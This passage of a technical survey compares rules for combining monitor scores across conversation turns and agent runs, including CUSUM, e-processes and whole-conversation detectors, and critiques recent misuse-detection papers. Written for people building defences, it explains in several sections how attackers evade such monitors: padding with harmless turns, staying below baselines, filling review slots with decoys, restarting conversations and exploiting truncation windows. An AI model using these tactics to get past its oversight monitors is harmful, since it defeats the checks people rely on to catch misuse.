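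The choice of rule could also change whether one monitor looked better than another. On the Mistral mathematics runs, a text-based monitor had an AUC of 0.669. The activation monitor scored lower with the maximum and matched it with the last step. Naagarajan and Streif had chosen the maximum in advance and kept it for their main results, which avoids the bias of picking the best-scoring rule afterwards.

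These were failures rather than misuse, and nobody was trying to hide them. An agent that miscalculates doesn't add harmless steps to lower its average score, so a rule that works on honest mistakes may do much worse against an attacker. The last-step rule is the clearest example, because an attacker can defeat it by ending the conversation with a harmless question. An average that gives more weight to recent turns has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

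The top-three mean is a reasonable compromise when an attack might have one bad item or several, and padding doesn't lower it. But it ignores everything after the third item, so twenty items at 0.4 get the same score as three. An attacker can also use fewer than three bad items, so that harmless ones fill the rest of the top three. If harmless items score 0.1, two items at 0.6 give a top-three mean of only 0.43, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

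A different trick is to fill the slots, which works when the rule also decides what somebody reads next. Suppose a reviewer or a stronger model sees only the three highest-scoring items. An attacker can add three harmless messages that the monitor scores above the real attack, such as questions about a crime novel. The reviewer then sees only those three and clears the conversation. A monitor that stores only a user's few most suspicious items between sessions has the same problem. Choosing some of the items at random, or skipping near-duplicates, makes the trick less reliable, but either change leaves fewer slots for the items that scored highest.

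## Running totals over conversation turns

The rules so far work on a finished set of scores. In a live conversation, the operator has to decide after every turn whether to step in, without knowing what comes next or how long the conversation will last.

Checking after every turn gives a test many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose an operator adds up the scores so far and raises an alarm if the total is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for harmless conversations. A single check raises a false alarm on 2.5% of harmless conversations. If the operator repeats the check after every turn, about 12.5% of harmless conversations trigger at least one false alarm within twenty turns and about 19% within a hundred, and the share approaches 100% as conversations get longer.

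The order of the scores matters too. In gradual escalation, the suspicious turns come late and close together. A plain sum would be the same if their scores were scattered through the conversation, and in that sum the harmless turns at the start cancel part of the evidence.

### One conversation, three running totals

Suppose that all scores are independent with standard deviation 1, and that their mean is 0 for harmless turns and 1 for attack turns. A turn with score $z$ then adds $z - 0.5$ to the log odds of an attack, by the likelihood-ratio formula for raw scores. The table shows a conversation with four harmless turns followed by six attack turns.

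| Turn | Score | Evidence | Running sum | CUSUM | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −2.6 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −2.3 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.9 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
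| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 11 |

No single turn scores high enough to be flagged. A rule that flags the conversation when any turn's score exceeds a threshold needs a threshold of 2.8 to keep the false alarm rate at 5% over twenty turns, and the highest score here is 1.8.

The oldest of the three procedures is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It adds up the evidence and stops as soon as the sum crosses one of two boundaries:

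$$\text{harmless if the sum} \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{attack if the sum} \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the operator will accept and $\beta$ is the acceptable share of missed attacks. No other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an update has made an AI agent worse at its job. Checking that an agent still passes 90% of its trials takes 109 trials with a fixed-size test, but about 52 with Wald's test if the agent has not become worse.

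With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the boundaries are −2.25 and 2.89. The running sum reaches −2.6 at turn 3, so the test classifies the conversation as harmless and ends two turns before the attack begins. Wald's test assumes that a conversation is an attack from its first turn or not at all. Harmless turns lower the sum by 0.5 on average, so about five turns of small talk are usually enough for the test to clear an attacker. The operator can remove the lower boundary and keep monitoring, but the sum must then rise by 3.0 during the attack to offset its fall over the first four turns.

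CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, removes that debt. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for noticing when a production line goes wrong partway through a run. In its general form,

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \text{evidence}_t - \text{baseline}), \qquad G_0 = 0.$$

In the example, CUSUM adds up each turn's score minus a baseline of 0.5, which is halfway between the harmless and attack averages. The evidence column shows the scores after this subtraction. The total cannot fall below zero, so the four harmless turns do not offset the suspicious turns that follow. With an alarm threshold of 4, CUSUM detects the attack at turn 9, the fifth suspicious turn. If the harmless and attack distributions are known, no procedure with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case detection delay.

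That threshold produces a false alarm about once every 340 harmless turns. Only a few percent of harmless 20-turn conversations would trigger one, but more than 40% of harmless 200-turn conversations would. CUSUM therefore limits the false alarm rate per turn, but the rate per conversation still rises with length.

An e-process limits the rate per conversation, however long the conversation lasts. One way to build it is to multiply the likelihood ratios:

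$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p_{\text{attack}}(s_i)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(s_i)}.$$

This is the exponential of the running sum. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds that the conversation is an attack. In a harmless conversation, each ratio has an average of exactly 1, because

$$\int p_{\text{harmless}}(s)\,\frac{p_{\text{attack}}(s)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(s)}\,ds = \int p_{\text{attack}}(s)\,ds = 1.$$

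The gambler can't expect to gain, and is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore gets a false alarm on at most 5% of harmless conversations. This limit holds even if the operator checks after every turn and stops at any time.

In the example, the e-process is at 11 after turn 10, because it too has to recover from the harmless start. One more turn with a score of 1.1 would take it past 20. The operator can shorten the delay by splitting the initial stake into twenty equal bets, one starting at each of the first twenty turns. The combined total is still an e-process, and it reaches 34 at turn 10. The alarm comes one turn later than with CUSUM, but the limit doesn't depend on the conversation's length.

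### CUSUM on multi-turn jailbreaks

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to misuse, aiming to raise an alarm before the model complies. After each user message, a classifier turned the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, into a risk score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. CUSUM took the log odds of $r_t$, subtracted the average log odds in harmless conversations, and added up the differences.

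When the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, SafeDream uses a small model to predict the next three turns, eight times with messages drawn from attacks and eight times with messages drawn from harmless chats. If the attack messages push the total much higher than the harmless ones do, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

On three sets of multi-turn jailbreaks, SafeDream had an AUC of about 0.91 and flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. It raised the alarm on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. Five monitors that judged each turn separately had false positive rates of 11.5% to 23.8% and on average raised the alarm only after the model had complied. At least one, WildGuard, was set to judge the model's response, so it had little chance of giving an early warning.

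Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

CUSUM cut false alarms by over 40%, but it also missed more attacks and caught them later. A stricter threshold without CUSUM would have a similar effect, and the comparison doesn't show which would do better at an equal false alarm rate. The third row is also odd, because the simulations can only add alarms. Removing the simulations should not have increased false alarms unless the training or the thresholds also changed.

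Shuffling the turns lowered the detector's AUC from 0.908 to 0.633, so its performance clearly depended on their order. But shuffling also lowered the AUC of a version that processed each turn independently, from 0.517 to 0.410, so shuffling probably did more than hide the escalation.

SafeDream's baseline makes the total drift upwards in harmless conversations, although Yan and colleagues expect it to stay near zero. They set the baseline at the harmless average, so harmless evidence is above it as often as below, but the total can't go below zero to offset the increases. If the evidence from each turn varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the total averages 1.3 after five harmless turns, 3.0 after twenty and 7.4 after a hundred. The main test conversations had about five turns, too few for the drift to show. A baseline somewhat above the harmless average, as in the worked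 example, would largely prevent the drift.

CUSUM may also count the same evidence repeatedly here, because each risk score comes from activations that reflect the whole conversation so far. One alarming word in the second message could raise every later score. The false alarm rate would probably be higher than 8% on ordinary traffic. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and Yan and colleagues replaced any that at least one of three safety classifiers flagged, which removed many of the borderline cases that cause false alarms.

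### E-processes on failing agents

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, studied task failure, where nobody is trying to hide anything. Their monitor is meant to stop an agent's run if it will end in a wrong answer. After each step, a "verifier", usually a language model, estimates how likely the run is to succeed. Here a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

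Thresholding such an estimate directly doesn't control false alarms, even if the estimate is accurate. Suppose 99% of runs are correctly estimated to have a 0.5% chance of success, and the other 1% a 50% chance. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

E-valuator builds an e-process from the verifier's scores instead. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step, which uses all the scores so far to estimate the probability $\hat{g}_t$ that the run will succeed. If $\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

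$$\hat{M}_t = \frac{1-\hat{g}_t}{\hat{g}_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This allows for scores that depend on one another, which the simple product doesn't. But Ville's inequality applies to the true ratio, and with an estimated ratio, more than a share $\alpha$ of successful runs can be flagged. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from data instead of using $1/\alpha$. It records the highest value that $\hat{M}_t$ reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, then chooses a threshold that, with high probability, at most a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs will exceed. Using the highest value accounts for the repeated checking, whatever the length of the run.

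The method kept false alarms within the target on all six datasets, which covered mathematics and question answering. The table shows the results for a 40% target on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated e-process, variant of the $1/\alpha$ threshold | 41% | 84% |
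| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, measured threshold | 12% | 36% |

Only the last two methods met the target. E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the verifier's score with a measured threshold, but it also stopped more than twice as many good runs, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the e-process and how much from a looser threshold. A 40% false alarm rate can be acceptable when stopping a run only saves computing costs, but it would be far too high for a monitor that ends people's conversations.

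### Whether the simpler rule is good enough

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a single fixed threshold on both task failure and misuse. The threshold monitor follows the any rule, raising an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. They set the threshold with the calculation used for p-values from a calibration set, applied to whole conversations or solutions. With 999 harmless conversations and a target of 1%, at most nine may contain an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, within the target. A stricter version adds a safety margin so the limit holds for nearly every calibration set.

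Schirmer and colleagues monitored two models for task failure as they worked on mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The stricter fixed threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator with its measured threshold, and caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. E-valuator with the $1/\alpha$ threshold exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral at targets of 5% and 10%, so the problem with estimated ratios also occurs in practice.

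The method that caught the most attacks differed between the two misuse datasets. Llama Guard scored the conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. E-valuator with the measured threshold caught the most attacks in these conversations, though no method caught 80%. On single harmful answers, scored token by token by a classifier trained to do so, the fixed thresholds caught the most, at close to 100%. The fixed thresholds also raised alarms earlier on both datasets, but the average delay includes only the attacks a method caught, so a method that catches additional difficult attacks late will look slower.

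The more elaborate test thus had no consistent advantage, and the quality of the scores mattered more than the method of combining them. One likely reason is that Llama Guard read the whole conversation up to each turn, so its scores already reflected evidence from earlier turns. A fixed threshold would probably do much worse on scores for isolated turns, such as those in the worked example.

Another misuse test fits this explanation. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) includes an experiment in which a conversation is flagged if any of its turns is flagged. When the paper's detector received only the current turn, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it received all the user's messages so far, those figures fell to 22.0% and 4.2%. Another classifier flagged every conversation in both set-ups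 because its threshold was far too low for the dataset.

### A threshold that flagged every harmless chat

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* shows how badly a threshold can fail on new data, in work that is again about misuse. Its Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, already mentioned for its weighted sum, updates this score after every turn:

$$\text{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,D_t + 0.45\,I_t + 0.20\,R_t.$$

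Here $D_t$ is the drift, $I_t$ the disclosure signal and $R_t$ the decline in refusals, measured over a window of six turns. The disclosure signal gives far more weight to a nearly complete profile of a person or organisation than to a few scattered facts. The conversation's score is the highest value so far.

The refusal signal is unreliable because it depends on keywords. It agreed with Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 excerpts. It also reacts late by design, at least a full window of turns after refusals begin to decline.

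The framework's learned variant, CRA-Net, replaces the fixed weights with a small recurrent network of about 52,000 parameters. After each turn, the network takes in eight numbers, including the three signals, and updates its risk estimate. Another version, CRA-Net DA, adds a training penalty if the network's internal state reveals the type of attack, so that the network learns features common to all types.

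*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* first calibrated the weighted sum on CoSafe, a public dataset. A threshold of 0.018 caught about 90% of the gradual attacks in CoSafe and flagged none of the other conversations. But the same threshold flagged all 120 harmless chats tested from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The cause was the length of the conversations. Every gradual attack in CoSafe has three user turns, and all the other conversations have one. A conversation with one turn cannot drift, so its score is almost zero, and the threshold only separated conversations with several turns from those with one. When harmless chats and attacks were of equal length, the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.083, which means it nearly always ranked the harmless chat as more dangerous. This happened because ordinary people change the subject more than these attackers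 did.

The learned variants also had trouble with carried-over thresholds. The next table shows results on 1,000 harmless ShareGPT chats and the framework's own benchmark of five kinds of attack.

| Variant | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Harmless chats flagged | Benchmark attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | Benchmark | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| CRA-Net DA | Benchmark | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
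| CRA-Net | Harmless chats | 0.774 | at most 1% | 64% |
| CRA-Net DA | Harmless chats | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

Calibrating the threshold on harmless chats solves the false alarm problem for those chats, but the rate on new chats could be higher. The last figure in the table looks wrong, because raising the threshold can't increase the share of attacks caught. If CRA-Net DA caught 90% at a threshold of 0.476, it can have caught at most 90% at 0.492, unless the two rows come from different training runs.

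A carried-over threshold can also be too strict. CRA-Net separated 750 human-written attacks from harmless chats of the same length with an AUC of 0.919. But the threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks on the synthetic benchmark caught only 20.7% of the human-written ones and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats.

### What the guarantees cover

Ville's inequality holds for every conversation length and stopping time, but only if the operator has the right distribution for harmless scores. Measured thresholds also depend on calibration conversations that resemble live traffic, and a new model, a new language or a product launch can change that traffic even without an attacker.

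As with the counting rules, the limit is an average over users, so it can hold overall but be exceeded for specialists. In the worked example, if a chemist's harmless turns score 0.6 on average instead of 0, each turn adds an average of 0.1 to the log of the e-process, and a long enough conversation is certain to cross any threshold.

A valid limit on false alarms may not cover the errors that matter. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when a model may stop reasoning and answer, notes that its limit applies to how often the method falsely detects a trend in the signal, not to how often stopping early leads to a wrong answer. Similarly, a misuse monitor can correctly detect a rise in scores that has an innocent cause, such as a novelist starting a murder scene.

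The false alarm rates in these studies are also far too high for a large service. Schirmer and colleagues report targets of 5% to 50%. To limit the rate to 0.01%, an e-process needs a threshold of 10,000, or 9.2 on the log scale. Each attack turn in the worked example adds 0.5 on average, so detection would take about 18 of them even if the conversation began with an attack turn. Estimating such a low rate directly would also take tens of thousands of harmless calibration conversations.

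None of these limits covers recall. Schirmer and colleagues show that an operator can instead calibrate on harmful cases and cap the share that the monitor misses. This worked on mathematics problems, but it raised more false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that their test can be reversed in the same way. For misuse, such a cap would apply only to attacks like those in the calibration set, and an attacker who learns how the monitor works has a strong incentive to try a different kind.

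### Staying below the baseline

An attacker can defeat a running total by keeping the evidence in each turn low. If every turn scores exactly 0.4 and the baseline is 0.5, CUSUM stays at zero. Few attackers can control their scores that precisely, and if the scores vary as much as harmless ones, chance runs of high scores will eventually set off the alarm. The next table gives the average number of turns before that happens for two settings with the same false alarm rate.

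| Average score per turn | Baseline 0.5, threshold 4 | Baseline 0.2, threshold 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmless) | 340 | 340 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 39 | 31 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |

Lowering the baseline helps a little against slow attacks but delays detection of fast ones by about two turns. An attack that needs twenty turns at an average score of 0.4 will still usually finish before either total triggers an alarm. An operator can run both totals side by side, but has to raise the thresholds slightly to keep the combined false alarm rate the same.

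Adding harmless turns has the same effect as softening the wording. With a baseline of 0.5, each harmless turn removes 0.5 from the total on average, so two of them cancel one turn that scores 1.5. The attacker has to insert them between the suspicious turns, because harmless turns can't lower a CUSUM total that is already at zero. This makes CUSUM harder to pad than a weighted sum that keeps subtracting for every clean item. Adding two harmless turns for each suspicious one also makes the attack three times as long, which matters if the operator limits the number of messages.

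### Forgetting old evidence

A total that never forgets is unfair to people who have long conversations. Over enough turns, chance alone will produce a suspicious stretch, and anyone whose normal scores are slightly above the baseline will build up a large total by doing nothing wrong. One remedy is to let old evidence fade:

$$F_t = 0.9\,F_{t-1} + s_t.$$

Evidence now loses half its weight in about seven turns, and after twenty harmless turns only 12% of the old total is left. Early evidence therefore fades whether it came from a misunderstanding or from part of an attack. Fading also limits the total that a slow attack can build up. With an average score of 0.4, the total levels off at around 4, whether the attack lasts fifty turns or five hundred. In harmless conversations the total has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so a threshold of 7 allows for ordinary variation but is well above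 the level where this attack's total settles.

E-processes have the opposite problem. They rarely raise false alarms in long harmless conversations, but harmless turns lower the e-process, so a later attack takes longer to detect. After 100 harmless turns, the log of the e-process in the worked example averages −50. An attack that raises the log by 0.5 per turn then needs about 106 turns to bring the e-process to the threshold of 20. Starting a new bet at every turn removes most of this delay, but the stakes have to add up to 1, so later bets must be smaller. If the bet that starts at turn $s$ gets a share of $1/(s(s+1))$, an attack starting at turn 101 takes about 25 turns to detect, roughly four times as long as if the bet had started there with the full stake.

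The easiest way to erase a total is to open a new conversation. The attacker in the first table could leave after turn 8, with CUSUM at 3.3, and start again from zero. If the limit applies to each conversation, suspicion can build up to that limit in every new one without being flagged. Restarting makes gradual escalation somewhat harder, because the attacker loses the earlier answers that made the next step seem normal. If the attacker pastes those answers into the new conversation, the monitor can read them. Restarting doesn't hinder a decomposition attack, because its pieces never depended on a shared conversation. An attacker who sends three or four pieces at a time can keep every total below the threshold.

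## Reading a conversation or agent run as a whole

A running total of separate scores can miss a well-made decomposition attack, because each piece may show no evidence of the attack on its own. An operator can instead use joint reading, in which the monitor receives several items together and judges them as a whole.

Consider the message "Now send it to the address I gave you earlier." This is harmless if "it" means some holiday photos, and harmful if it means a stolen customer list. A monitor that reads only this message has to give it the same score both times. If the other messages in the two conversations also score alike, no way of combining the scores can separate them. Let $f$ be the monitor's score for one item and $g$ the aggregation rule. Then

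$$f(x_i) = f(y_i) \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; g\big(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n)\big) = g\big(f(y_1), \ldots, f(y_n)\big).$$

Whether $g$ is a sum, a CUSUM total or a neural network, its only inputs are the separate scores, which don't show what the pieces of content mean together. A joint monitor scores the content itself, so it can connect the customer list in message 3 with the address in message 9.

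### Why joint reading still needs a rule

A live conversation keeps growing, so the operator reruns the monitor on everything so far after each new message or agent action. In the notation of Pramod and colleagues, $\sigma_t$ is the score of the first $t$ messages, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $C$ is the set of points at which the monitor runs. The first flag comes at

$$t^* = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta\}.$$

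Stopping the run at the first flag applies the any rule to growing prefixes of one conversation instead of to separate messages.

The false positive rate therefore still rises with the number of readings, and the corrections for repeated testing apply here too. It probably rises more slowly than with separate messages, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones and the monitor tends to repeat its mistakes. The rule also can't take account of evidence that arrives late. Suppose a user asks how quickly a dead body cools, then explains two messages later that the question is for a detective novel. The monitor may give the longer conversation a low score, but the conversation will already have ended if the earlier prefix crossed the threshold. Averaging the prefix scores would avoid this, but the first message would count towards every score.

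### TurnGate: finding the turn that completes the harm

If the harm builds up gradually, the operator has to decide when to step in. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose stepping in at the "closure turn", the first turn at which delivering the model's answer would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. This turn depends on the answers as well as the questions, since a question may be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer with the missing detail. Their monitor, TurnGate, therefore reads the conversation so far, the new question and the model's draft answer, then either delivers the draft or replaces it with a refusal.

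To generate training data, an automated attacker pursued harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity through innocent-looking questions. It tried several possible next questions, backtracked after refusals, and stopped when an evaluator judged that it had collected enough information. The turn where it stopped became the closure label. For comparison, the same program held information-gathering conversations about harmless goals with similar technical vocabulary. This produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, from 400 goals of each kind.

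TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Shen and colleagues first trained it on the correct decision at each turn, then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- Delivering an answer before the closure turn earns a reward, and delivering the closing answer costs a penalty.
- Blocking at the closure turn earns a reward, and blocking earlier costs a penalty that can shrink as the closure turn approaches.
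- Blocking a harmless conversation at any turn costs a penalty.

The table gives results on conversations about goals that TurnGate had not seen in training.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at closure | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, questions only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
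| GPT-5.2, questions and answers | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Training on the closure turn made the largest difference. GPT-5.2 could also read the draft answers, but it missed more than four times as many attacks as TurnGate at about the same false positive rate. The comparison doesn't show how much of TurnGate's success comes from seeing the answers, because the versions that saw only the questions weren't trained on the closure turn.

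The early blocks came about two turns before closure on average, which follows from the reported average distance of 1.02 turns over all blocked attacks. Blocking a real attack two turns early does no damage, but the false alarms on 16.6% of harmless conversations are a problem. If one conversation in 10,000 were hostile, that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms for every real one. The rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, since Shen and colleagues chose harmless conversations that resembled attacks, but it would have to be many times lower to solve this.

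Versions trained on a single subject blocked far fewer harmless conversations in that subject than the combined version did, at 2.6% in chemistry and 7.1% in cybersecurity. They missed 11.8% and 20.8% of attacks, about as many on average as the combined version. Specialised monitors might therefore work better if the operator can tell which one a conversation needs. They did much worse outside their subject. The chemistry version missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, and the cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks while blocking 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations.

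Shen and colleagues also let the attacker target TurnGate live and change course after each block. The attacker reached its goal in 26% of cases after one round of five attempts, and in just under 68% after five rounds. The other defences did worse, but an attacker who can keep trying still usually succeeds against TurnGate. TurnGate's objective rewards the monitor for delivering every answer before the closing one, so an attacker can also collect all but the last piece and look for that piece in a new conversation or elsewhere.

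### Summaries of turns instead of scores

Reading everything together takes a lot of computation, because most monitors use a kind of neural network that compares each token with every other. If it reads 24 turns of 256 tokens as one text, such a network makes $6{,}144^2$, or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that makes fewer comparisons by working at two levels.

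A language encoder first reads each turn separately, which takes $24 \times 256^2$, or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer. For each turn it produces a summary of 768 numbers and keeps a representation of every token. A second, smaller network then compares the summaries, so it can recognise patterns such as a return to a request the model refused earlier. It can also look up individual tokens in any turn. This preserves much more information for relating the turns than a single score per turn would.

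Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks, and tested it on another 14,038.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Comparing summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looking up tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averaging the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without this training | 78.3% | 5.8% |

In the last two rows, a good encoder with a crude average caught about the same share of jailbreaks as a much larger general model. Replacing the average with a network that relates the turns to one another raised recall by 16.5 percentage points and reduced false positives.

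In a small experiment within the test, Llama 3.3 70B judged each conversation three times, once each for the user's intent, the possible harm and known jailbreak tactics. Flagging a conversation on any one of the three verdicts gave a recall of 47.1% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. Requiring two of the three lowered recall to 37.0% and the false positive rate to 3.2%. Each verdict alone missed most of the attacks, and combining them by either rule still missed more than half.

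The 2.8% false positive rate is for one verdict on a finished conversation. An operator who reruns the detector after every turn and acts on the first flag would see a higher rate. The recall figure covers many tactics. Only about 4% of the training jailbreaks were decompositions, so recall on decompositions could be well below the average.

Whole-conversation detectors can also learn shortcuts, such as relying on conversation length. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, tried to predict whether a multi-turn jailbreak would succeed from the path the conversation took through a space of meanings. Their classifiers had an AUC of 0.99, almost entirely because failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit, whereas successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When every conversation had six turns, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Hu and colleagues included long harmless conversations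 to discourage this shortcut, but their main results mix conversations of 2 to 102 turns.

Their detector reads only the latest 24 turns, and only the first 256 tokens of each. An attacker could therefore evade it by following the revealing turns with enough small talk, or by putting the revealing sentence late in a long message.

### THRD: three judges and a permanent refusal

Both detectors needed thousands of labelled attacks. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use only prompts. One prompt rates the current message from 1 to 5, another decides whether the conversation as a whole is heading towards harm, and a third decides whether the model's previous answer might help somebody cause harm. With $R$ for the rating, the total for a turn is

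$$F = R + \Big(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\Big)\sqrt{\alpha H^2 + \beta A^2}.$$

Here $H$ and $A$ are the penalties from the history judge and the answer judge, each either zero or a fixed amount, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The penalties count in full when the current message is rated 1, half when it is rated 3, and not at all when it is rated 5. A suspicious history can therefore raise the total for a message that looks innocent, as messages in a decomposition attack often do.

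The model answers normally up to a total of 2, answers with extra safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. THRD also adds a penalty when the total has risen over three turns. As written, the condition includes totals that stay level, so a uniformly harmless conversation would get the penalty too. After one refusal, the system refuses everything else in the conversation.

Ma and colleagues tested it with two automated multi-turn attacks on two small open models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, and with THRD 0.2% to 4.0%. They then removed parts of the system against the harder attack, on Llama-3-8B:

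| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Without the answer judge | 17.1% |
| Without the rating of the current message | 25.4% |
| Without the history judge | 26.1% |
| Without the history and answer judges | 33.3% |

The history judge thus contributed a lot, even though the current message already had its own rating. The system caught only 18% of attacks on one model and 29% on the other at the first turn, and most of the rest at the second. Shuffling the history raised the success rate of the other attack only from about 0.7% to 1.3%, so the turns' content mattered more than their order.

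The false positive test is much weaker because it uses only single questions, which don't test the history judge or the permanent refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% on one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% on the other. At a 1% false positive rate per turn, 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations would trip an any rule and end in a refusal that the user could not undo. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too conservative for general use.

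The answer judge also works one turn late, because it examines an answer that the user already has. This can be soon enough against gradual escalation, but not if the answer supplied the last missing piece. TurnGate avoids this delay by checking drafts.

### When an agent's run becomes harmful

An agent can do damage directly, by sending an email or moving money, so timing matters even more than in a conversation. The Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues measures it on about 6,200 agent runs:

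- 1,165 runs of ordinary or split-up tasks, 582 of them harmful
- 582 versions of the harmful runs with harmless requests mixed in
- 1,644 copies of harmful runs that end with the agent refusing
- 2,828 runs in which a tool result contains a malicious instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881.

The tasks come from two earlier benchmarks. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote most of the agents' messages and simulated the tools. It needed to be given the goal to write convincing attacks, and this might have left clues in them that a real attack would not contain. To check, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 attacks without giving it the goal, and the AUC of the monitor they tested barely changed.

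Each harmful run has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. In the phishing run, the window opens at message 25, when the agent decides to send the phishing email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data. Drafting the email at message 14 doesn't count, because an unsent draft harms nobody. The median window is ten messages long for split-up attacks and two for injected instructions. Claude Opus 5 marked where the windows for split-up attacks open, without seeing the attacker's goal. A second model marked exactly the same message in 27 of 40 runs, so the opening point is somewhat uncertain.

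The benchmark compares 17 monitor configurations, 14 of them prompts for a general model and three based on ready-made safety classifiers. They differ in what they read, when they run and what they judge. The table shows results for four of the prompts, run on Gemma 4 against split-up attacks, with at most 10% of harmless runs flagged. The third column uses whichever threshold put the most first flags inside the window on the test runs themselves. The fourth column uses a threshold set in advance on a random tenth of the harmless runs, with results averaged over 500 such draws.

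| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks caught | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Full history; the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Full history; the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 26% |
| Quotations from the history; the agent's suspiciousness | 93% | 50% | 36% |

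Reading the history clearly helps a monitor catch attacks. It also raised the AUC by 0.033 to 0.089 over reading one message, across the nine models that ran both versions. It helps much less with timing. With a threshold fixed in advance, the monitor that read one message placed more first flags in the window than the monitor that read everything and judged the agent's action.

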